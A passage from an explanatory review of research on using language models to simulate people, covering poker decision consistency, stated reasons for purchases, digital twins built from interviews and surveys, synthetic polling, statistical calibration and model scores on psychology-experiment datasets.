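This is positive when $e$ is greater than $c/(P+c)$, known as the pot odds. For example, with 50 chips in the pot and 10 to call, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. A player with an equity of 0.42 gains 15.2 chips on average by calling. Wang's rule was to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. Here the player should raise, because 0.42 is above 0.217.

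In a hand with these figures, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote down both numbers, stated the rule correctly and decided to call. It explained that the hand had "marginal strength against multiple opponents". A check that compared only its stated decision with its move would have found nothing wrong.

Wang first measured whether models do what they have decided. A program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last one as the decision. By this measure, Haiku acted against its decision 26.4% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 22.0%. But players often mention moves they don't intend to make, and the program could mistake these for decisions. When Wang read the decision from a separate, labelled line, the mismatch was 0.7% for Haiku and 1.8% for Gemini. It was 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length, though only 62% of its replies included the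 line. A researcher who searches a simulated parent's messages for signs of a decision could make the same mistake, for instance if the parent writes that she should buy the package but can't.

To check whether decisions followed from the reasoning, Wang had Haiku write its equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision on separate lines. In 62.1% of 1,928 complete replies, the decision matched the result of applying the rule to a computer's estimate of the equity. Wang sorted the errors by cause and repeated the test on DeepSeek.

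| Cause of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Equity misjudged by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Rule misapplied to reasonable figures | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Close decision | 28.8% | 40.1% |

Haiku misapplied the rule 218 times, and 99.5% of these mistakes were too cautious. It called, checked (stayed in without betting) or folded when its own figures meant it should raise. Its equity was on average 0.19 above the threshold for raising, so these weren't borderline cases. Wang argues that poor arithmetic would have caused mistakes in both directions, and that phrases like "a weak hand" were overriding the rule.

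The rule may explain part of this pattern. When nobody has bet, staying in costs nothing, so the pot odds are zero and the rule requires a raise with any equity above 0.05, though many sensible players would check. Because the rule requires a raise so often, it also creates many more chances to err by being too cautious than by being too bold.

Wang then told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no qualitative caveats. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the rule rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. This fits Wang's explanation, but the new prompt also said that Haiku must raise whenever the rule required it, even with a weak-looking hand. The improvement may have come from that instruction rather than the ban on caveats. Almost all of the remaining misapplications still erred toward caution.

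Wang suggests that a similar pull towards caution could make characters with different personas behave alike in other simulations. That is plausible, but the poker results can't establish it, because they concern a model's consistency with its own stated rule and no people played. Many real players have never heard of pot odds, and those who have may lose their nerve with a weak-looking hand. A model that followed the rule perfectly would have high process fidelity but would imitate most of these players poorly.

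### Reasons for buying sunscreen

To test whether a model's reasons resemble people's, researchers need to know people's reasons. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) asked 94 women in India to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy each of three sunscreen concepts, and then to explain why. One concept was Ayurvedic, one was from a dermatologist and one was Korean.

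A language model that couldn't see the ratings coded each explanation under seven headings, such as price, safety and trust in the evidence. A heading scored +1 if it was a reason to buy, −1 if it was a reason not to, and 0 if the woman didn't mention it. A woman who thought the Korean product too expensive for daily use would score −1 on price. Pandey and Jajoo then fitted a regression that predicted the rating $Y$ as

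$$Y \approx f(D, K, X, Z),$$

where $D$ describes the woman, $K$ her experience with sunscreen, $X$ the product and $Z$ her coded reasons. Without the reasons, predictions for women outside the fitting sample were off by an average of 0.863 points. Including the reasons cut this to 0.625.

Next, a model from the GPT-5 family tried to produce the reasons from $D$, $K$ and $X$, without seeing what the woman wrote or how she rated the product. Pandey and Jajoo put the model's reasons into the same regression for 30 difficult cases.

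| Reasons used | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.278 |
| None | 1.760 |
| Human reasons shuffled between cases | 1.853 |
| The model's | 2.276 |

Predictions were worse with the model's reasons than with none. On average, only 21% of the headings that the model marked as relevant for a woman were ones she had used. The model tended to repeat the product's selling points. One woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, so the natural ingredients counted against the product. A model may count them as a reason to buy because the product description presents them as an advantage. A manufacturer that relied on the model's reasons might emphasize plant-based ingredients on the label when it should be publishing test results.

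The human reasons had an advantage, because the women wrote them after giving their ratings. Someone who has just marked "probably would not buy" will naturally list objections, whether or not those objections caused the rating. Pandey and Jajoo therefore don't claim that the reasons caused the ratings. But this advantage doesn't explain why the model's reasons made predictions worse than having no reasons did. That happened perhaps partly because the regression had learned from human reasons to rely on them heavily, so wrong ones made its predictions much worse. Thirty difficult cases about one product also can't show how often a model would get the reasons wrong in general, although reasons taken from other simulated survey answers often made predictions worse too.

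### Thinking aloud and thinking like someone

People sometimes describe their thoughts while they work, which avoids the problem of reasons written afterwards. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used 630 remarks by ten students solving chemistry problems, and had GPT-4.1 play a novice and supply the next remark. The students' remarks were brief and disjointed, but after one student said "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 offered to lay things out step by step and worked through most of the problem.

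When the model could also see the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutoring program's feedback, its remarks followed even more smoothly from what came before, whereas the students' own remarks jumped around. GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students, who got about 36% of the steps right. It gave them an average chance of 69%, which rose to 83% with the extra information. The prompt included little about how novices think, so a more detailed one might do better.

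A harder task is to carry one person's way of thinking into a new subject. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected papers by 217 AI researchers and treated the introductions as a record of how each one chooses and approaches problems. The models were given a researcher's earlier papers and had to work out an approach to a problem from the researcher's newest topic, which those papers didn't cover, so copying old methods wouldn't be enough. A researcher who always starts by questioning the data, for example, should do so again on the new topic.

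Three senior doctoral students judged 100 outputs for each combination of model and material. When GPT-5.1 had the earlier papers, they found no relation to the researcher's thinking in 9% of its outputs, simple imitation of past work in 51%, a failed attempt at the researcher's way of thinking in 38%, and success in 2%. When it had other papers on the new topic by the same researcher, the success rate rose only to 4%. With the same two sets of papers, a large Qwen3 model succeeded in 0% and 1% of cases.

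The judges agreed only moderately, scoring 0.43 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judges also didn't rate the researchers' real papers in the same way, so it is unclear how many of those would have passed. An introduction is also a polished argument that an author writes after the work is done, often with help from colleagues and reviewers.

Automatic scoring was much more favorable. GPT-5-nano rated from 1 to 5 how well each output matched the researcher's usual starting assumptions. GPT-5.1 scored 4.26 when given the researcher's earlier papers, 4.08 when given someone else's, and 4.16 when given none. A score above 4 therefore mostly reflects a sensible approach that would suit many researchers.

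When Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on many researchers at once, its wording became closer to theirs, but its score for starting assumptions fell from 3.02 to 2.81. Prompts based on theories of cognition did better, especially with a small Qwen3 model, whose score rose from 3.51 to 4.01. Some of that gain may just be better reasoning in general, because the automatic scores do little to distinguish one researcher from another.

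### Matching reasons as well as actions

Kim and Boggust (2026), in *What People Almost Did*, propose human reasons as a standard for judging simulations. Their example is a health service that makes automated calls to pregnant women. One woman misses a call because she shares a phone with her household, and another because she doesn't trust the caller. A simulation could reproduce the number of missed calls but get the reasons wrong, leading the service to spend its money on building trust when the women needed another way to get the message.

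Kim and Boggust call a simulation representationally adequate if its agents' reasoning matches what members of the population would say in the same situation. They suggest that researchers record the scenario, the reasoning and the action together. In one such record, a teenager thinks about posting that she has had a bad day, worries that two friends will share screenshots, and deletes the draft. Data on posts alone would not distinguish her from a teenager who never thought of posting.

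Whether a simulation is good enough depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. A simulation of these teenagers might be good enough to study whether fear of gossip keeps them quiet, but useless for studying addiction to the platform. It also needs the right mix of reasons across the teenagers. If it gets the number of silent teenagers right but attributes fear of gossip to the wrong ones, a platform that relied on it would protect the wrong people.

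Kim and Boggust leave open how to measure adequacy. They suggest asking members of the population whether they recognize the reasoning, comparing it with existing research, and checking how common each reason is. All three methods depend to some extent on what people say about their own reasons, and people may not know their real reasons.

Psychologists have long disagreed about how well people know their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and instead name a cause that seems plausible. In one experiment they describe, people who felt they had freely chosen to write essays against their own opinions often changed their minds. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

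If that is right, a model could match people's stated reasons perfectly and still be wrong about why they act. Models learn from a huge amount of text in which people explain themselves, so they should be good at producing the plausible causes that Nisbett and Wilson describe.

More recent evidence is more favorable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine features, and then said how much each feature had mattered. The researchers also estimated how much each feature mattered from the choices. For the average person, the reports and estimates correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 in a study of films. People were more accurate about themselves than observers who had seen all their choices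 and earned money for accuracy, so they weren't just inferring their reasons from what they had picked.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues listed the features on the screen, whereas the people in the essay experiment had no reason to suspect that writing the essay would change their minds. Parents comparing two packages by price and number of introductions are more like the people choosing homes, so their reasons are probably worth asking for. The parents may be less reliable about whether the salesman's manner put them off.

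What people say while deciding can also help predict their choices. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) used recordings of 72 people who talked through a series of gambles. A language model built mathematical models of their decisions. For about 60% of the people, models built from both their words and their choices fitted new choices better than models built from their choices alone.

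*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that researchers can study a language model more directly than a person, because they can examine its internal activity instead of relying on its explanation. Kim and Boggust suggest editing one reason in a trace and seeing whether the action changes, much as Jia and Mu did with maths. Nobody can edit the women's thoughts this way, but a health service can change their circumstances. It could give some of them their own phones and do the same for their simulated counterparts. If sharing a phone makes them miss calls, both groups should then answer more often, whatever reasons they gave.

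## Digital twins tested against the people they copy

To give each of those women a simulated counterpart, the health service would need digital twins. A digital twin is a model prompted with one real person's data and asked to answer as that person. Most of the characters in earlier studies were invented or stood for a type, so researchers could compare them only with a profile or a group. A twin has an original who can answer the same questions. (Algorithmic fidelity, by contrast, concerns only groups.)

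### Building a twin and scoring it

Researchers collect data about a person, usually through an interview or a long questionnaire. They put all the data into the model's context, tell the model to imitate the person, and ask it a question that the data don't include. The person answers the same question separately.

There are two common ways to compare the answers. Accuracy measures how close they are:

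$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{average gap between person and twin}}{\text{range of the scale}}.$$

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Correlation across people measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that give higher answers than other twins.

A twin can do well on accuracy and fail completely on correlation. Suppose Ann and Ben each rate three statements from 1 to 7, and the model ignores their data and gives a typical answer for both.

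| Statement | Ann | Ben | Both twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| My family matters to me | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Most strangers are honest | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| I enjoy filling in tax forms | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The average gap is half a point, so accuracy is 0.92. Ann's three answers correlate perfectly with her twin's, and Ben's correlate at 0.96, because nearly everyone rates family above tax forms. But both twins give the same answer to each statement, so they can't show whether Ann or Ben trusts strangers more, or help a company decide which of them to call first.

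### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans

The best-known favourable result comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,052 people to represent the United States by age, gender, race, region, education and politics. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for two hours about subjects from their life story to their views on policing, and asked follow-up questions, producing transcripts that averaged 6,491 words. To avoid tailoring the questions to their own tests, the researchers used an interview script that sociologists had written for another project. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, a language model also reviewed each transcript from the perspective of an expert, such as an economist or a social psychologist, and commented on the person.

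The participants then completed surveys, economic games and experiments, and did them all again two weeks later. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and attitudes, they repeated their earlier answers 81.25% of the time. The twins matched those answers 68.85% of the time. Dividing the twins' rate by the participants' rate gives a normalized accuracy of 0.85.

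Dividing the twins' accuracy by people's own consistency is reasonable, since a twin can't be expected to predict an answer that the person changes within two weeks. However, it also raises the scores of weak predictions. Random guessing would be right 27.03% of the time, which becomes 0.33 after the division. The twins covered about 77% of the distance between guessing and people's own consistency.

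The interviews clearly improved the twins' scores on this survey. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, and twins given a paragraph the person had written scored 0.70. Twins given interviews with a random 80% removed still scored 0.79. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries gave 0.83, which suggests that the facts in the interviews mattered more than the way people talked.

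On the Big Five personality traits, the normalized correlation was 0.80 for twins built from the two-hour interviews and 0.55 for twins given only four demographic facts. The games, which people played for real money, included the Trust Game, a public goods game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the games, the interview-based twins had a normalized correlation of 0.66, and their average error was no smaller than that of the demographic twins.

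The twins also took part in five published experiments. The same four of the five effects appeared in both the human participants and the twins. The effect sizes correlated at 0.98, but the correlation falls to about 0.75 without one experiment whose reported human effect, 9.45 standard deviations, was far larger than the rest. Effects could also be much larger in the twins than in people, and one was 0.33 standard deviations in people but 2.97 in their twins. A company testing two advertisements this way might learn which was better but would badly overestimate the difference.

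### Nineteen new studies

Toubia, Gui and colleagues built a second set of twins from *Twin-2K-500*, their public dataset of over 2,000 Americans. Each person answered more than 500 questions in about 145 minutes over four sessions. In a first test, the twins matched people's answers 88% as accurately as people matched their own answers when retested, but they reproduced only about half of the experimental effects. Most of the test questions came from well-known studies, whose results may have been in the model's training data.

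Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore invited the same people back for 19 new studies. Altogether 1,784 people took part, most of them in several studies. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as how willing someone was to share a news article or apply for a job. Each twin was GPT-4.1 with about 128,000 characters of one person's earlier answers in its context. The researchers compared these twins with versions given less information.

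| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 sounds respectable, but a model with no information about the person came within 0.014 of it. Adding hundreds of answers to the 14 demographic facts made no detectable difference to accuracy. It did improve the correlation, though only to about the level of the correlation between height and intelligence. (The uninformed model's correlation is above zero because some outcomes combined people who had seen different versions of a question.)

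Peng and colleagues use an example to explain how correlation can improve while accuracy doesn't. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might predict 3 for both, missing each answer by one point. Full twins might predict 3 and 5, which are also off by one point each but put the two people in the right order. The real answers to that question showed a similar pattern, with correlation rising from 0.105 to 0.555 and accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

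People's own inconsistency explains some of the low average correlation, but probably not much. Random variation in people's answers lowers the correlation a twin can achieve by a factor equal to the square root of the answers' reliability. Even if reliability were as low as 0.5, correcting for this would raise the average correlation only from 0.197 to 0.28.

Changing the model did not help either. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the dataset, and Centaur, the model trained on human experiments. The highest correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero. Condensing each person's data to a tenth of the length made little difference. Correlations tended to be higher on cognitive questions and lower on political questions and those where one answer was more socially acceptable than another.

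The twins' group averages were off by an average of 0.352 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues compare this to the error from averaging the answers of about 10 people. Surveying more people reduces that error, but adding more twins with the same bias does not remove the bias.

### How the twins went wrong

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and described five distortions. They had not predicted these distortions, so the list is exploratory.

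The twins were too much alike, with answers that varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On scales converted to run from 0 to 1, a twin's answers differed by an average of 0.252 from those of the person it copied, but by only 0.175 from those the model gave with no information about anyone.

The full twins also stayed close to demographic stereotypes, with an average distance of 0.132 from the demographic twins. This comparison is a little unfair, because a person's answers contain day-to-day variation that no model could share, and two versions of one model will often agree for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. The two kinds of twin were almost equally accurate, which is stronger evidence that the extra data had little influence.

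Twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Moderates' twins may have scored better partly because an answer near the middle of a scale can't be far from a middling guess. The link with income is harder to explain that way, and it would matter to a charity that used twins to plan services for poor families.

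The fourth distortion was that the twins held some opinions more strongly than the people they copied. They thought people were fairer and more trustworthy, and were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found targeted advertising less intrusive. A technology company that surveyed these twins about its own products would get more favorable answers than the real people would give.

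### Better informed than their originals

Peng and colleagues call the fifth distortion hyper-rationality. On questions with correct answers, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge, while the people they copied did not. The twins' answers also reflected better intuition about numbers. The twins were more likely to choose what to watch online based on how it would influence later recommendations.

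The twins in the study did not reproduce two common effects in human choice, the attraction effect and the compromise effect. Suppose the matchmaking service sells three introductions for $500 or eight for $1,000. If it adds a package of six for $1,000, which nobody should buy, people tend to choose the eight more often (the attraction effect). If it instead adds a deluxe package for $2,000, more people choose the $1,000 package because it is now the middle option (the compromise effect). If the service tested its price list on twins like these, it would conclude that the extra packages made no difference.

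A third quirk is that people tend to keep whatever option is already selected for them. The twins showed no such default effect in a newly designed study but a strong one in a classic version. Peng and colleagues think the published result probably influenced the model's answers through its training text. This is a serious problem for anyone who checks a simulation by repeating well-known experiments.

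The model's context also included each person's answers, including their mistakes, to 85 questions from tests of cognitive ability and 48 from experiments on biases. The model still answered new questions as a better-informed person would. Balog and Bakken found much the same when they told models to play fifth-graders.

### Whether the two studies conflict

A score of 85% and a correlation of 0.20 seem to describe different technologies, but the researchers measured different things.

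| | Park and colleagues (2024) | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data on each person | Two-hour interview | More than 500 survey answers |
| Test | Standard surveys, games and published experiments | 19 new studies |
| Accuracy | Same answer chosen, divided by the person's retest score | Closeness on a scale, undivided |
| Correlation | Across questions, for each person | Across people, for each question |

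The last row matters most. Ann's twin scored a correlation of 1.00 across questions without using anything about Ann. Social scientists more often want to know which people will vote for a candidate or buy a product, which requires the correlation across people.

In a later version of their study, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and adopted several of Peng's tests. They compared demographic twins with twins that also had the person's interview and answers to other survey questions. On the General Social Survey, the demographic twins agreed with their originals 61% of the time and with a completely uninformed model 75% of the time, which repeats Peng's finding. The richer twins agreed more with their originals (73%) than with the uninformed model (64%). People agreed with themselves 80% of the time.

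Twins can therefore capture individuals better than the Funhouse Mirrors results suggest. The newer model may be part of the reason. The questions were also closer to the data, since the interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring about four in ten. A person's life story is less likely to settle how she would respond to a newly invented experiment. (Records of psychology experiments offer another test of how much facts about a person help.)

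The richer data reduced most of the distortions by around half. The spread of the twins' answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human spread. Their experimental effects were still too large, with a median of 4.9 times the human size, compared with 8.2 times for demographic twins. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who used the better twins to plan a study would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people needed.

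The richer twins were no less hyper-rational than the demographic twins. On Park's index of how strongly choices in the games favoured the option that earns the most, the richer twins scored 0.043 and the demographic twins 0.042, compared with 0.013 for people. With choices on a scale from 0 to 1, the richer twins' average error was 0.29. Predicting the group average for everybody would have given an error of 0.28, and people who played again two weeks later differed from their own first choices by 0.21.

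The two studies agree on this point. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may show what people value but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. A longer interview may not close this gap between stated and revealed preferences.

### Polls of simulated voters

A pollster only needs to predict the share of each group that holds an opinion, not what each person thinks. Errors about individuals could cancel out if they go in different directions.

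The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, tested whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, finds that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

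A simulation can exaggerate the differences between groups and still get the overall result right. Suppose 55% of people in the countryside and 45% in the cities support a new law, and the two groups are the same size. If a simulation puts support at 80% and 20%, its overall figure is still 50%, which is correct. Checking only that figure would miss the error, but a politician who read the breakdown would think the law divided the country far more than it does.

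The Pew Research Center has also noted that AI estimates in earlier research understated how much the public disagrees. A simulation can make this error while also exaggerating the differences between groups. If nearly every simulated farmer supports a law and nearly every simulated city-dweller opposes it, the groups are too far apart and the people within each are too much alike.

*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, comes from Verasight, a company that surveys real people and so has an interest in the answer. Its simulated poll came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions, and neither more data nor newer models helped. Other pollsters ask about presidential approval constantly, so a model could reproduce the published figures without simulating any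 voters.

Elections test synthetic polls against outcomes that no model could have learned in advance. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 races and puts the typical error in the margin between the two parties at 8.3 points for synthetic polls and 6.4 for averages of real ones. That 1.9-point gap is smaller than the rest of the evidence might suggest, given how few races there were and how large both errors were.

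### Correcting the twins with real answers

A biased simulation can still be useful if researchers question some real people as well and measure the bias. This is called statistical calibration. Let $f(X)$ be the answer of a twin built from data $X$, and let $Y$ be the real person's answer. With $N$ people who have only twins, and $n$ others who have answered alongside theirs, the estimate of the population's average answer is

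$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[Y_i - f(X_i)\big].$$

The first term is the simulated average, and the second is the average gap between people and their own twins.

Suppose the matchmaking service wants to know how many introductions a month its customers would like. It builds 10,000 twins, whose answers average 6.0. It also questions 100 randomly chosen parents, whose answers average 4.0, while their twins' answers average 5.8. The parents' average is 1.8 lower than their twins', so the service's estimate for all its customers is 6.0 − 1.8 = 4.2.

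The service could have used 4.0 without consulting the twins. The twins raise that estimate by 0.2 because the 100 parents' twins asked for 0.2 fewer introductions than twins in general, which suggests that the sample happened to include too many parents who want few introductions. If every twin asked for two introductions too many, both twin averages would be too high by two and the error would cancel.

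How much that hint is worth depends on the correlation across people. If twins who ask for more introductions rarely belong to parents who want more, the 0.2 is mostly noise and the service should give it little weight. Let $\bar Y$ be the average answer of the 100 parents, $\bar f_n$ that of their twins and $\bar f_N$ that of the other twins. The weighted version is

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda(\bar f_N - \bar f_n),$$

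where $\lambda = 1$ gives the previous formula and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the twins. Let $\sigma$ and $\tau$ be the standard deviations of people's and twins' answers, and $\rho$ their correlation. With unlimited twins, $\bar f_N$ has no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 - 2\lambda\rho\sigma\tau + \lambda^2\tau^2}{n}.$$

This is smallest when $\lambda = \rho\sigma/\tau$, where it equals

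$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}(1-\rho^2).$$

Without twins the variance is $\sigma^2/n$, so twins can reduce it by at most a fraction $\rho^2$. If the correlation is 0.2, the reduction is at most 4%, however many twins the service builds.

| Correlation across people | Cut in variance | Sample without twins that is as precise as 100 people with them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 104 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 133 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 278 |

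The weight also matters. Suppose parents' answers have a standard deviation of 2 and twins' answers 1.4, with a correlation of 0.2. The best weight is then 0.29, which moves the estimate from 4.0 to 4.06. A weight of 1 would move it to 4.2 and make its variance 21% higher than if the service had not used the twins.

The saving depends on the square of the correlation, so it varies a lot between questions. On the question about lacking control, where full data raised the correlation to 0.555, the saving would be about 31%, but at a correlation of 0.2, adding twins to a survey of 1,000 people helps as much as adding 42 respondents. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of tests, so building twins for a single survey would be a poor way to save money. They recommend collecting such data when researchers will use the simulation for many purposes.

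### When the correction is valid

*This human study did not involve human subjects* contrasts calibration with the more common practice of showing that simulated and human answers are interchangeable. In that practice, researchers find that a model agrees with people in one setting, then use it without people in a related one, where its errors may be larger. Calibration measures the model's errors in the study itself, so it can give an unbiased estimate even from a poor model.

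The paper cites a test by Cui and colleagues on 156 published experiments that shows why agreement with human results can be misleading evidence that models are interchangeable with people. Language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A model with both figures would be about as likely to produce a significant effect where the human study found none as where it found one.

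Calibration requires the 100 parents to be a random sample of the population that the 10,000 twins represent. If only satisfied customers agree to answer, the service will measure the gap for the wrong people. Parents and twins must also answer the same question in the same circumstances, and the twins must use the same model and prompt throughout. The method corrects the twins only towards what people report. If parents say they would pay $900 but in practice pay no more than $700, the calibrated estimate will be close to $900.

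Exploratory research needs fewer safeguards, because a researcher who uses simulated people to find confusing instructions or choose between designs still runs the final experiment on real people.

Predicting what customers will do requires new human answers for each new question. A gap of −1.8 introductions doesn't show how far the twins are wrong on prices, and a gap measured at $1,000 may not hold at $700. To calibrate a forecast of the discount's effect, the service would have to offer the discount to some real parents.

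## Models tested on records of psychology experiments

Researchers have gathered millions of answers from past psychology experiments into large collections, which saves the expense of collecting new answers. They use these collections to compare language models across hundreds of experiments and to train models to choose as people do.

Each record is a transcript of one participant's session, with the instructions, what appeared on each trial and what the participant did. In one experiment, people saw strings of letters and pressed E for an English word and R for anything else. One participant correctly rejected "bunkpunk" but also rejected "seaplane". A model that always gives the right answer would fail to predict this participant's response to "seaplane".

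### Scoring a model on every choice

The model reads the transcript up to a choice and gives each possible response a probability. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to what the person did on choice $i$, its average negative log-likelihood over $N$ choices is

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i.$$

Lower scores are better. A model that was certain of every choice and always right would score 0, and one that gave each of two options a 50% chance would score 0.693.

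Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines ten times and picks the left one seven times. Three models each give the left machine a fixed probability.

| Probability given to the left machine | Average NLL |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.611 |
| 99% | 1.389 |

A model that assigns 99% probability to an option predicts the same choice as one that assigns it 70%, but it gives almost no probability to three of the choices the person made, so it scores worse than a coin toss. Unlike a count of correct guesses, this measure penalises a model for failing to reflect how much human choices vary.

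Predicting choices in a recorded experiment is easier than running a full simulation, because the model sees what the person really did after each choice and its mistakes never carry over to the next trial. In a full simulation, such as one of a customer, the model has to continue from its own replies.

### What post-training changes

Psych-201, released in May 2026, contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions. The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison.

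They report the differences as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The average loss was 0.11 after training to follow instructions, 0.14 after training to reason and 0.07 after training to handle images. The loss grew with each generation of instruction-following models in the Qwen family.

| Generation | Loss from instruction training ($d$) |
|---|---|
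| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models improved over the same period, so a newer post-trained model isn't necessarily worse than an older one.

Overconfidence, as in the slot-machine model that gave 99%, may be part of the problem, but post-training must also change which option the model favours. If post-trained models were only overconfident, their favourite option would match the person's choice as often as it did before post-training. Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often in experiments with a fixed set of options.

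The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. A base model picks up human mistakes from ordinary writing, and training for correct answers would tend to remove them. Using the post-trained models' usual chat format made their predictions worse.

These effects are small. Researchers conventionally call a $d$ of 0.2 small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.14 would mean that a randomly chosen score from the reasoning model was worse than one from its base about 54% of the time. But some human choices are obvious and others close to random, which spreads out any model's scores and makes $d$ smaller.

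*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) gives a better sense of scale. It compared two models' predictions of how programmers answer questions about code. The average NLLs were 1.63 and 1.85, a difference with a $d$ of 0.17. Since $e^{0.22}$ is about 1.25, the better model typically assigned the human answer 25% more probability. Researchers calculate $d$ in several ways, so converting it to a probability ratio is rough. The losses in Psych-201 are therefore probably large enough to matter, but much too small to explain a simulation in which nobody reaches agreement. The strongest evidence in Psych-201 is how consistently the loss appears across model families and sizes.

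### Facts about the participant

Psych-201 also includes facts about many participants, such as age, gender, nationality, education and psychiatric diagnoses. Binz and colleagues put these facts before the transcript as a short interview in which, for example, the participant gives their age as 35. If persona prompts help a model predict individuals, adding the interview should have improved its scores.

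They hardly changed, with effects from a $d$ of −0.02 (a slight loss) to 0.02 (a slight gain). The effect was just as small in experiments on how behaviour develops with age, where a participant's age should be useful. Digital twins had a similar weakness, with low correlations across people even when the model was given hundreds of a person's answers.

This result is weaker evidence against persona prompts than it first appears, because halfway through a session the model already has many of the person's own choices as input, and these may predict the next choice better than the person's age would. A persona prompt should matter most for the first few choices, when the model has no other information about the person, and an average over the whole session could hide a benefit there. Still, a company that already has a customer's history probably gains little by adding her age and nationality.

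### Predicting groups

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predict the answers of groups instead of individuals. For each question, the model predicted what share of a group chose each answer. The questions came from 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, gambles and moral dilemmas, with participants from more than 130 countries.

If $P$ is the human distribution of answers, $Q$ the model's and $U$ an even split, the score is

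$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right).$$

TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 70 of 100 people would divert a runaway train. An even split is off by 20 people. A model that predicts 60 is off by 10 and scores 50, while a model that predicts 95 is off by 25 and scores −25. (In practice, the researchers divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, so that evenly split questions don't cause a division by zero.)

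The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. These models are now old, and scores rose steadily with model size, so current ones may well do better. More reasoning made little difference, raising o4-mini's score from 27.8 to 29.0 and lowering Claude's from 40.8 to 39.5. Reasoning modes similarly failed to help characters reach agreement in negotiations.

The models predicted survey opinions better than they predicted choices about risk or moral dilemmas. On conspiracy beliefs and Machiavellianism, the willingness to manipulate others, even the best models were often less accurate than a guess that divided people evenly among the possible answers. This is probably because developers train models to avoid such attitudes. A company that used these models to estimate how many customers would cheat on a refund might get a figure that is much too low.

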